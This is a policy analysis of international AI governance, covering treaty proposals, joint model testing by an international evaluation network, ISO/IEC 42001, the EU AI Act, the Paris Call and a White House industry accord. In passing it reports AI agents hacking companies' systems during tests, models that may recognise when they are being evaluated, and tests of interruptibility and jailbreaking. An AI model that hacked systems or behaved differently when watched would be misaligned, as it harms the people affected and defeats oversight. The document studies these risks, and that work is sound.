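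The proposal is less clear about doubtful cases. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet states have to pause development only when the institutes determine that it does. If tests of a model's interruptibility are inconclusive, the institutes are not convinced that the model is safe, so training should presumably stop. But no state has to stop it, because the institutes have not determined that the model is dangerous. Such cases would probably be common, since Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as an immature science that cannot certify a model as safe.

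The recommendations also do not cover disagreements between institutes. A Chinese institute might find an American model too dangerous when its American counterpart does not. The treaty would be easier to sign than a ban, because a government would not have to stop anything on the day it joined. Complying would be harder later, when foreign testers asked it to halt an expensive training run that its own testers thought was fine.

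### Rivals, latecomers and outsiders

The claim that small groups bargain faster has a poor record here. Three years after the US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco to talk about AI, their countries still have no working telephone line for it. By contrast, the UN held its first Global Dialogue eleven months after deciding to, though only for discussion. The United States and the Soviet Union also needed nine years of intermittent negotiation to conclude START, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty. The speed of negotiation seems to depend at least as much on what governments have to give up as on how many take part.

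Washington and Beijing also distrust each other. On 15 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had agreed to protect their AI supply chains, in part by preventing the theft and smuggling of technology. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In July, Chinese commentators had attributed the American request for AI talks to fear of losing the race, Asia Times reported.

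Supporters can fairly reply that arms control is for rivals, since countries that trusted each other would have little need of it. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips, so they make verification central to their treaty. Whether the checks would work is partly a technical question, but there is also a political obstacle, because the side in the lead may see no reason to accept them. Trump said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

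A two-country agreement would also lose its value as other countries caught up. Scher and colleagues say that a halt must eventually cover every country, and they estimate that the next developer will reach today's frontier in only a couple of years. Open-weight models could shorten that time. The founders would therefore have to quickly persuade other governments to join, which would involve much of the bargaining they had hoped to avoid.

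Those governments might well resent the terms. Under the draft treaty, only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. E would have to join or go without those chips, despite having had no part in writing the rule. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join because of the founders' influence. Hesitant countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and those that still refused would face sanctions.

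Scher and colleagues model parts of their draft treaty on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea, which joined and later left, acquired them too. That record is good for most purposes but would be a failure for the draft treaty, because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

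When journalists asked about the American supply-chain declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. Brazil or Kenya could raise the same objection to a two-member council.

A more modest version of the case avoids much of this. The GCSP article argues that governments almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. It claims that in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical ways of reducing risk and built on them. For AI, it proposes limiting cooperation to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Companies would report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

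The history is a good reason to start with a narrow subject, but a weaker reason to start with few members, since governments drew up the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute at a 1956 conference at UN headquarters. The scientists who called in October for a registry of security incidents also kept to a narrow subject, and they wanted an international body to run the registry.

Few governments would object if the United States and China simply warned each other about dangerous incidents, but other countries need the warnings too. If an American company's AI agents broke into a bank in country E, the planned channel would let the United States alert China, while E's government might have to learn of the break-in from the bank.

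## The case for different national rules joined by common tests

The United States and China could agree on how to test AI without accepting each other's laws or those of a UN body. Supporters of this approach would let each country keep its own rules and decide what to do with the test results.

Suppose countries A, C and E agree on one test of how well a model can break into computer networks. Based on the result, A might order the developer to fix the model, and C might keep the model out of hospitals until it was fixed. E, which has no AI law, could at least warn its banks. None of them would have to change its laws to match the others.

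Specialists use the term "interoperability" for compatibility between national rules. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for example when several countries write the same standard into law. They find that companies often cannot tell which rules apply to them or whom to hire to check their compliance, and they cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would save money if many regulators accepted the same test.

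Supporters also argue that technical agreement can survive political hostility. France and Germany both signed the Metre Convention in 1875, four years after their war ended, because traders and scientists in both countries needed the same units. The two governments did not have to trust each other before they agreed on a metre, although a dangerous model is much harder to define.

Japan's government has taken a position close to this. On 9 November 2026, France hosted a meeting on AI security, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined online. According to her account, reprinted in ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), Japan shares the goal of making frontier AI safe, but "various approaches are possible, including the form that supervision takes" (translated). She wanted governments to discuss those approaches internationally and to cooperate more closely on assessing risks and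 sharing information. Japan could therefore supervise its companies lightly while the EU supervised its own strictly, with both using the same evidence.

### The Network and its joint tests

The Network already does some of this work. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China was not among them. Each member takes part through its AI safety institute or a similar office.

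In December 2025 the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name describes the work better, since the Network measures models and has no power to regulate them. Politics probably mattered too. Earlier that year, the British government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American government had turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Network survived the renaming, which is some evidence that technical cooperation can continue despite political disagreement.

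In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They examined its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when it should have relied on a text it was given. The exercise was a pilot to learn how laboratories in different countries could test one model together. A government would not learn much about catastrophic risk from tests on these subjects.

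Laboratories can get different results from the same model for mundane reasons. One may rent the model from a provider that has compressed its parameters to save memory, so the laboratories are not testing exactly the same thing. They may word the instructions differently or set different levels of randomness for the model's answers. One grader may accept "about forty" where another requires "41".

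Chance adds to the difference. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests, and two laboratories each test it on a different set of 120. Even with identical methods, their results will differ by more than five percentage points about one time in five. A regulator who did not know this might conclude that one laboratory was careless, or that the developer had altered the model.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They found that the safeguards varied in strength with the language and the kind of harm.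 A developer's test in English is therefore poor evidence of how the model will respond to a user in Kenya who writes in Kiswahili.

The graders also disagreed. The testers used people and another language model to judge the answers, and the automated judge was not equally reliable everywhere. The testers concluded that translators must adapt prompts to local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions. If A had relied on the automated judge and C on human reviewers, they could have reported different safety scores for the same answers.

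The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. Members ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open-weight and closed models, focusing more on how to conduct such tests than on which model did best.

The choice of test method matters more when the system being tested is an agent. If one laboratory lets an agent take fifty steps and another stops it at thirty, the first may see it complete a break-in that the second records as a failure. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but when the ability is dangerous, a government should give more weight to the test that allows more steps, because a real attacker would not stop the agent at thirty.

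In eight months the members' joint tests had moved from academic questions to fraud and hacking, which supports the claim that technical cooperation can grow. But the Network's report on the third exercise names participants from every one of the ten founding members except the United States. A common test of frontier models is much less useful without the country where most of their developers are based.

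### What testers still cannot measure

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) is an attempt to agree on what testers need to learn next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to its list of research priorities, which followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They included staff of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They contributed as individuals, so their governments and employers have not accepted anything in it. It is still hard to imagine officials from the same countries agreeing on so long a document.

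Much of what the contributors agreed on concerns things nobody can yet do well. Benchmark scores do not reliably predict how an agent will behave in ordinary use, and the contributors want tests that predict this better. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Casper and Mindermann report that models have surpassed experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. But a high score does not show how much a model would help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon. To measure that, researchers need uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. The contributors want these studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, because a government could not decide whether to forbid a release just by knowing that the model improved people's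 performance by, say, 20 per cent.

Open-weight models need a different test, in which testers retrain them for harmful purposes before release, as somebody in D might, and see how dangerous they become. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are only three to twelve months behind the best closed ones. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to understand the oversight system. The Network had a mild form of this problem with its automated judges.

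### The path of a standard

A common test can spread from country to country in four steps. Engineers write the method as an international standard, a legislature or regulator refers to it in its rules, a qualified tester certifies that a company meets it, and another country accepts the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has got further through these steps than most.

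The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. Their members are national standards organisations, and those from the United States and China both take part in the joint committee on AI. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. No country has a veto, so countries that cannot agree on a treaty can still agree on a standard.

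World Trade Organization rules require member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A government that writes an unusual test for foreign products may therefore have to justify it to its trading partners.

At least one law has named ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, listed the standard among the frameworks for judging a company's risk management. The act covered discrimination, for instance in hiring or lending. Faveri and colleagues note that a task force was already working on changes to the act in 2025.

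The third step also works. Auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and a second standard, published in 2025, covers what auditors must be able to do. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. Eighteen months later it disclosed that Claude had breached three companies' systems during testing. Even a careful audit could have missed this risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess its risks, assign responsibility for them and review its own performance, and an auditor can confirm all of that without checking whether the model would attack other people's computers.

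For the safety of frontier models, then, the chain is already weak when the engineers write the standard, because they chose to standardise management rather than model behaviour. A hospital in C learns from the certificate that its supplier has procedures, but not whether the model can be interrupted.

The process fails at official recognition. Private arrangements between the bodies that approve auditors help customers in one country accept a certificate issued in another, but governments have been more cautious. The EU does not treat ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with its AI Act, and European standards bodies began writing a separate standard for quality management. They had good reason, because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act starts from the health, safety and rights of other people.

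The AI Act allows mutual recognition of certifiers. If the EU has an agreement with another country, it can authorise certifiers from that country to assess high-risk systems, such as certain medical products. This does not cover general-purpose models, which the European Commission checks.

Even close allies are at an early stage of coordinating their AI tests. Britain and Canada signed a partnership on AI safety science in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026. Under the new terms, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints, they will collaborate on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practice and will explore "coordinated evaluation activities". If two friendly governments with similar legal systems and a shared intelligence network are still exploring whether to coordinate their tests after more than two years, governments that distrust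 each other will probably need longer.

### The EU's powers and the OECD's questionnaire

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including against foreign companies. A foreign provider must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact.

The Commission can demand documents from the company and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and the company may have to provide access to the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

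This is the strongest link available to the common-tests approach. It gives a test result consequences for a company in A without A's consent or a treaty. If the Commission used the Network's methods, a developer would have good reason to perform well on them everywhere. But the power applies only in the EU market, and E's government would have no right to see the Commission's findings.

The Hiroshima AI Process relies on voluntary cooperation instead. Japan launched it in 2023 while chairing the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Callegari and Alaamer's *Diverging paths to AI governance* describes its parts as a set of principles, a code of conduct and a voluntary reporting framework, with a group of supporters from more than 50 countries and regions. Under the principles published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, organisations should not develop or deploy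 advanced systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights". The principles include no number or test for deciding which risks are "substantial".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does comparative policy research, runs the reporting framework. It opened in February 2025, and 20 organisations took part in the first round. Each participant completes the same questionnaire on topics such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

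A government without a testing institute can read these reports for free and ask a supplier why its answers are less detailed than a competitor's. Companies write the answers themselves, though, so two developers can both report that they test for loss of control even if one spent a month on it and the other an afternoon. Developers can also choose not to answer the questionnaire.

Callegari and Alaamer think the process can connect national systems without replacing them. They also warn that many developing countries risk having standards shaped for them elsewhere. That problem would remain even if the OECD's form were compulsory, because the people who design a test decide which dangers and languages it covers. Kenya's membership of the Network is therefore useful, and the second exercise included Kiswahili.

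### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a joint declaration from France's meeting on 9 November, is an attempt to bring these pieces together. In it, governments, companies and civil society groups say they want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the participants had three priorities: stronger independent evaluation of models, common standards for assessing and reporting serious incidents, and a clearer division of responsibility.

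The signatories promised a common evaluation framework that would draw on the Network's work and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. A hospital in C could then compare two models from different countries in one place, which it cannot do now.

They would strengthen early warnings of incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Governments would also open confidential channels for whistle-blowers. To divide responsibility, developers committed to disclose what their models can do and where they fail, let qualified outsiders evaluate them, and provide ways of interrupting them, while governments committed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. E would benefit from that clarity, since its bank might otherwise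 have to sue a foreign developer under rules that weren't written for such a case.

The signatory countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan, but ASCII reports that Japan chose not to sign. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, explained it was too early to prejudge any particular approach.

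Press accounts also differ on the number of companies. Libnanews (2026) counts seven and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, counts ten. ABC Color's report explains the difference by noting that executives of seven companies attended the meeting. The heads of ten signed the Call, according to the Canadian prime minister's office, whose list appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had hacked it in July. Four civil society groups also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

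The absences are a problem for supporters of this approach. Britain's prime minister and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but neither government signed. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, BetaKit reports. Common tests should be the easiest thing for governments to agree on, because they leave national law unchanged. Yet Japan, which had just argued for different approaches to supervision, declined to endorse even a non-binding text. The Call is still open to new signatories.

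The signatories accepted no binding deadlines or sanctions and named no international authority that could order a company to suspend a model, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out. They also let companies decide how deeply outsiders may examine their systems. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had "nothing against anything in the statement" but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

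### If governments ignore the result

Suppose the Network agrees on a test in which a model attacks a simulated hospital network, and every laboratory finds that the model succeeds in 30 attempts out of 100. C allows no more than 10 successes and bans the model. A allows 50, so the company keeps selling it there, and D has no limit. The three governments have measured the danger accurately and agree about it, but E's hospitals are no safer than before.

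Mutual recognition could make matters worse. If C had promised to accept A's approval rather than just A's test results, it would have to admit a model that exceeded C's own limit. Companies would have reason to seek approval in the country with the highest limit. Faveri and colleagues hope that consistent rules will discourage companies from shopping for a lenient regulator, but the rules can do this only if countries agree on the limit as well as the test.

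Supporters can answer that governments need a common scale before they can agree on a limit. When the ministers in Seoul planned to propose thresholds, their institutes had not yet run a joint test. With a trusted figure of 30, C can at least ask A to defend its limit of 50. C can also act alone, and if its market is as large as the EU's, the company may fix the model for everyone.

They can add that a known test result is harder to ignore than a suspicion. Even in countries that permit the model, hospitals may refuse to buy it and insurers may refuse to cover it. An official who allowed it would also have to explain that decision after an accident.

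This answer assumes that people can see the result. The Paris Call's signatories promised to publish only what is not sensitive, and a detailed finding that a model can hack into hospitals is very likely to count as sensitive. If the finding is withheld, A's government could ignore it without much embarrassment. Casper and Mindermann also give the critics some support, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

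Common tests therefore help most where a government already has the power to act on the results, as the Commission now has. They help E least, because it could read the repository but its market is too small to influence a foreign company. Governments could reduce the problem without agreeing on a single limit if each published in advance the score at which it would restrict a model. A could still choose 50, but it would have to publish that limit before its own company's model scored 30.

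## The case against global rules

A government that publishes its limit in advance still chooses that limit itself, and the fourth group wants international coordination to go no further. In this view, governments may regulate AI at home and warn each other of accidents, but they should not make one set of rules for the world.

Opponents of global rules argue that little is known about which AI rules work. If many governments try different rules, each can copy what succeeds elsewhere, and a bad choice does limited damage. A global rule would commit every country to one guess and would be hard to renegotiate. Honest governments would obey it more closely than dishonest ones. Whoever wrote it would also gain power over a technology that every government wants for its economy and army.

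### Who opposes global rules

President Trump told Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

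In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and advised suspicion when a large established company asks for safety regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. He is objecting to regulation at any level, including by the US government.

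Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, makes a narrower argument. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he accepted that AI needs policy frameworks, some of them regulatory, to earn the public's trust. But he said that governance serves particular people and "so it must be local". This argument is compatible with strict national laws.

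Some scholars also object to global control. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) that a global AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, though he supported constant communication between countries and agreements on some malicious uses. The economist Bryan Caplan argued more broadly in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own.

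### Mistakes that every country would share

Kratsios warned in Delhi against repeating the history of nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance but went unused for decades. That history supports his case in a way he did not mention, because countries made different choices. Italy closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum and Germany closed its last ones in 2023, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. If a world body had imposed Italy's choice on every country, none could have learned from France's experience.

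Suppose ten countries each have a one in ten chance of writing a badly mistaken AI rule, independently of the others. On average, one country gets it wrong and can learn from the other nine. If they instead adopt a single rule that is just as likely to be mistaken, there is a one in ten chance that all ten get it wrong together.

This is a good reason for separate rules when the likely mistake is being too strict, since a country that bans a useful medical system mostly harms its own patients. It is a poor reason when the likely mistake is being too lax about a model that can attack foreign networks, because one lax country can endanger everyone. If each rule independently has a 10 per cent chance of being badly mistaken, the chance that at least one of ten is badly mistaken is about 65 per cent. Real governments copy each other, so the gap between ten rules and one would be smaller, but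 the argument for separate rules is still much weaker for frontier models than for hospital software.

The nuclear example also shows that a global rule can be limited to the danger it is meant to prevent. International rules against the spread of nuclear weapons applied in Italy and Germany, but left each country free to decide whether to build nuclear power stations.

Countries that use the same AI systems can also share a mistake, even without a common rule. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, wants American-led systems to be "the global default", according to a speech published by the Hudson Institute. If he succeeds, a flaw in one popular American model will reach most countries at once.

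Better drafting can only partly answer the objection that global rules weaken self-government. A country's voters can replace a legislature that passes a foolish AI law, but they cannot replace an international body. If that body adopts a foolish rule, their government must either get other members' consent to change it or leave the regime.

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control" over AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he added that broad overregulation increases the danger that governments will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, answered that regulation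 stays with sovereign jurisdictions. Gill was right about the Panel and the Dialogue, but his answer would not cover a future institution with powers of inspection.

Shortly before Kratsios spoke, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked for a global framework because a few countries and companies held "such immense power over the rest of the world". Both men fear concentrated power, but Kabba thinks it already exists. Kratsios said in Delhi that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States, which gives Kabba's view some support. Neither those foreign users nor their governments helped to write Washington's AI rules, so for C and E the alternative to global rules is partly rule by A.

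### Faults that better drafting could fix

The fear of losing an advantage is reasonable for some rules but not others. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power used in training at a level that both A and its main rival had already passed. New models in both countries could use the same amount, so A's lead would shrink or disappear. Freezing training at current levels might preserve the lead, and a duty to report escaped AI agents would barely affect it.

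American companies have also promised their own government that they would monitor and audit their models. If other countries required Chinese companies to do the same, the United States would lose nothing and might gain, because its rivals would take on a burden that American companies had already accepted.

The fear of cheating has a precedent. President Nixon gave up America's offensive biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built an enormous programme to develop them. The treaty had no inspectors, so its supporters can blame its design for the failure. Whether inspectors could find a hidden AI training run is a technical question. The United States told the UN committee on disarmament in 2025 that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements, though it called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive".

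Some rules would be worth obeying even if nobody could detect violations. A country that makes its companies contain their AI agents protects its own banks as well as foreign ones, so it benefits whatever its rivals do. Stopping training while a rival secretly continued would be much riskier.

Kratsios also argues that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". A $2 million outside audit would be a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue but could ruin a start-up that had raised $3 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting developers whose models fall below some level of computing power or ability.

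Incumbents can shape national rules just as easily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met American officials at the White House in August 2026 to discuss how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with this secrecy. If incumbents captured a global body, that would still be harder to undo, because a start-up could not move to a country with different rules.

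Opponents of global rules worry more about authoritarian governments. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that Xi Jinping said the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded, could set governance rules. China's domestic rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". If a global standard counted political criticism as unsafe, a chatbot in country C might refuse to discuss Tibet with a Chinese exile living there.

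The best protection is a narrow standard. Testers don't have to judge anyone's political opinions to measure whether a model breaks into a network or resists being stopped. The founding agreement could also require every member's consent before the body takes up a new subject. Opponents can reply that international organisations often find ways to widen their work, and a government that cares about free speech would have to keep watching for this.

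The complaint about trade barriers is stronger against national rules than global ones. A national regulator can protect a local company by requiring a test that only that company has the equipment to run. A common test would make this harder, as long as no country added its own requirements. When Vance complained in Paris about the burden on American companies, he was mostly criticizing the EU, which wrote its rules without anyone else's agreement.

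### Supply chains instead of safety rules

The Trump administration does cooperate with other countries on AI, on subjects it chooses. It does so mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led coalition that works to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies AI depends on. After a summit in June 2026, the coalition included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics have called it unfocused and centred on the United States, and noted that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

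On 15 November, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories call it a shared endeavour to protect sensitive technologies, including the software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications networks.

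They do not commit to testing models or reporting accidents, and they set no limits on what a model may do. The closest they come is a proposed working group on AI "security and resilience", which is one of five working groups.

The declaration could still improve safety by accident. If "sensitive technologies" covers a model's parameters, as it probably does, better protection against theft would make it harder for D to get a stolen copy, but it would not stop D from getting a copy that the developer had published. The signatories also define the danger mainly as a hostile power gaining an advantage, so they would largely overlook a friendly company that lost control of its own model.

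Even these partners did not agree on vocabulary. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence".

More governments may have joined since. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). Signing does not mean that a government rejects global rules, since Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also signed the leaders' call in September for international control of frontier models.

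### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal, a conservative American news site, quotes the accord's four layers of controls in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
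|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking | What result is too dangerous |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and see that faults are fixed | How quickly |
| Outside auditor | To let an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Who the auditor is and which tests it uses |
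| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that faults are fixed | Whether anyone outside sees the reports |

On paper, the accord's safety commitments go further than those in the San Francisco Declaration or the New Delhi summit text. The promise to prevent hacking addresses what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done during tests. The outside auditor matters too, because companies would otherwise assess their own work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. Two companies could hire auditors of very different strictness and both comply.

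The companies also agreed to meet and set standards together. This is close to the capture by incumbents that Kratsios and Vance warn about, because the six largest interests involved would decide what counts as good practice for everyone else. Their standards might spread abroad with their products, and E would then live under rules written in California, without the vote that even a weak UN body would give it.

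The signatories leave open the possibility of legislation, writing that as the technology changes, "it may make sense to codify these steps". In June, Trump had also ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an article from an American law firm, describes the accord as a move towards lighter regulation and quotes Trump's term for it, "self-policing". A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February 2027.

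### Safety talks with a rival

The same administration has agreed to exchange testing methods and incident warnings with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the agreement on 10 November. He said the two governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, but that the talks would guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and show how two countries could reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

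Kratsios had given a more principled explanation at the Security Council, perhaps without intending to. He said the path to a better world lay partly in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and the sovereignty of nations, according to the United Nations transcript. On that view, Washington and Beijing may make any agreement they like, because each enforces it at home and can withdraw from it. He rejects a central body that tells them what to do.

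This position is consistent, but it excludes less than the speeches suggest. Governments could negotiate common tests, a treaty on reporting incidents or even limits on training without creating a central authority. In the same speech, Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risks" as a danger to progress. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's wish, fourteen months later, to keep human judgement "firmly in command".

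The administration has also applied the distinction unevenly. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration even though Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. Yet in November it did not sign the Paris Call, which was just as voluntary.

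## Whether countries mean the same thing by safety

A government that signs a text on safe AI, whether voluntary or binding, commits only to its own understanding of "safe". Country C may want a hospital model that treats patients of every background alike, while Country A may want a model that cannot help anyone make nerve gas. Both could sign the same text and honor it as they understand it, yet fail to do what the other expected. Governments' official lists of AI risks show how much their definitions differ.

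### What the lists contain

China has two important lists of AI risks. One is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released with China's computer emergency centre in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as guidance, not law, and says it covers nearly thirty risks. The other list is an appendix to *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard for chatbots and similar services. The standard took effect in November 2025 and supports the official registration and testing of services that can shape public opinion.

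The EU's list is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. It requires every signatory to assess four risks and gives a longer set of examples to consider when looking for others.

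The clearest US text is a state law, California's SB 53, since Congress was still debating its own thresholds and reporting rules in July 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk by its scale, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and by what the model does to cause it. The Indian entries in the table come from the opening of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) and from government summaries, so they show India's top priorities, not all of its concerns.

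| Risk | China's framework | China's standard | EU code | California law | Indian summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | No | Yes, one of the four | Yes | Human control "wherever possible" |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes, one of the four | Yes | Only "national security" in general |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Only attacks on the model itself | Yes, one of the four | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Only "national security" in general |
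| Discrimination | Yes | Yes, nine kinds | Among the wider examples | No | Yes |
| Harmful political content | Yes | Yes, first on the list | Yes, as mass manipulation | No | Misinformation and deepfakes |
| Job loss | Yes | No | Only "economic security" | No | No |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Two of the entries for China's framework are based partly on its first version, from 2024. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists cyberattacks and disruption of the global supply chain among the risks in that version. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the new version keeps the old structure and adds detail.

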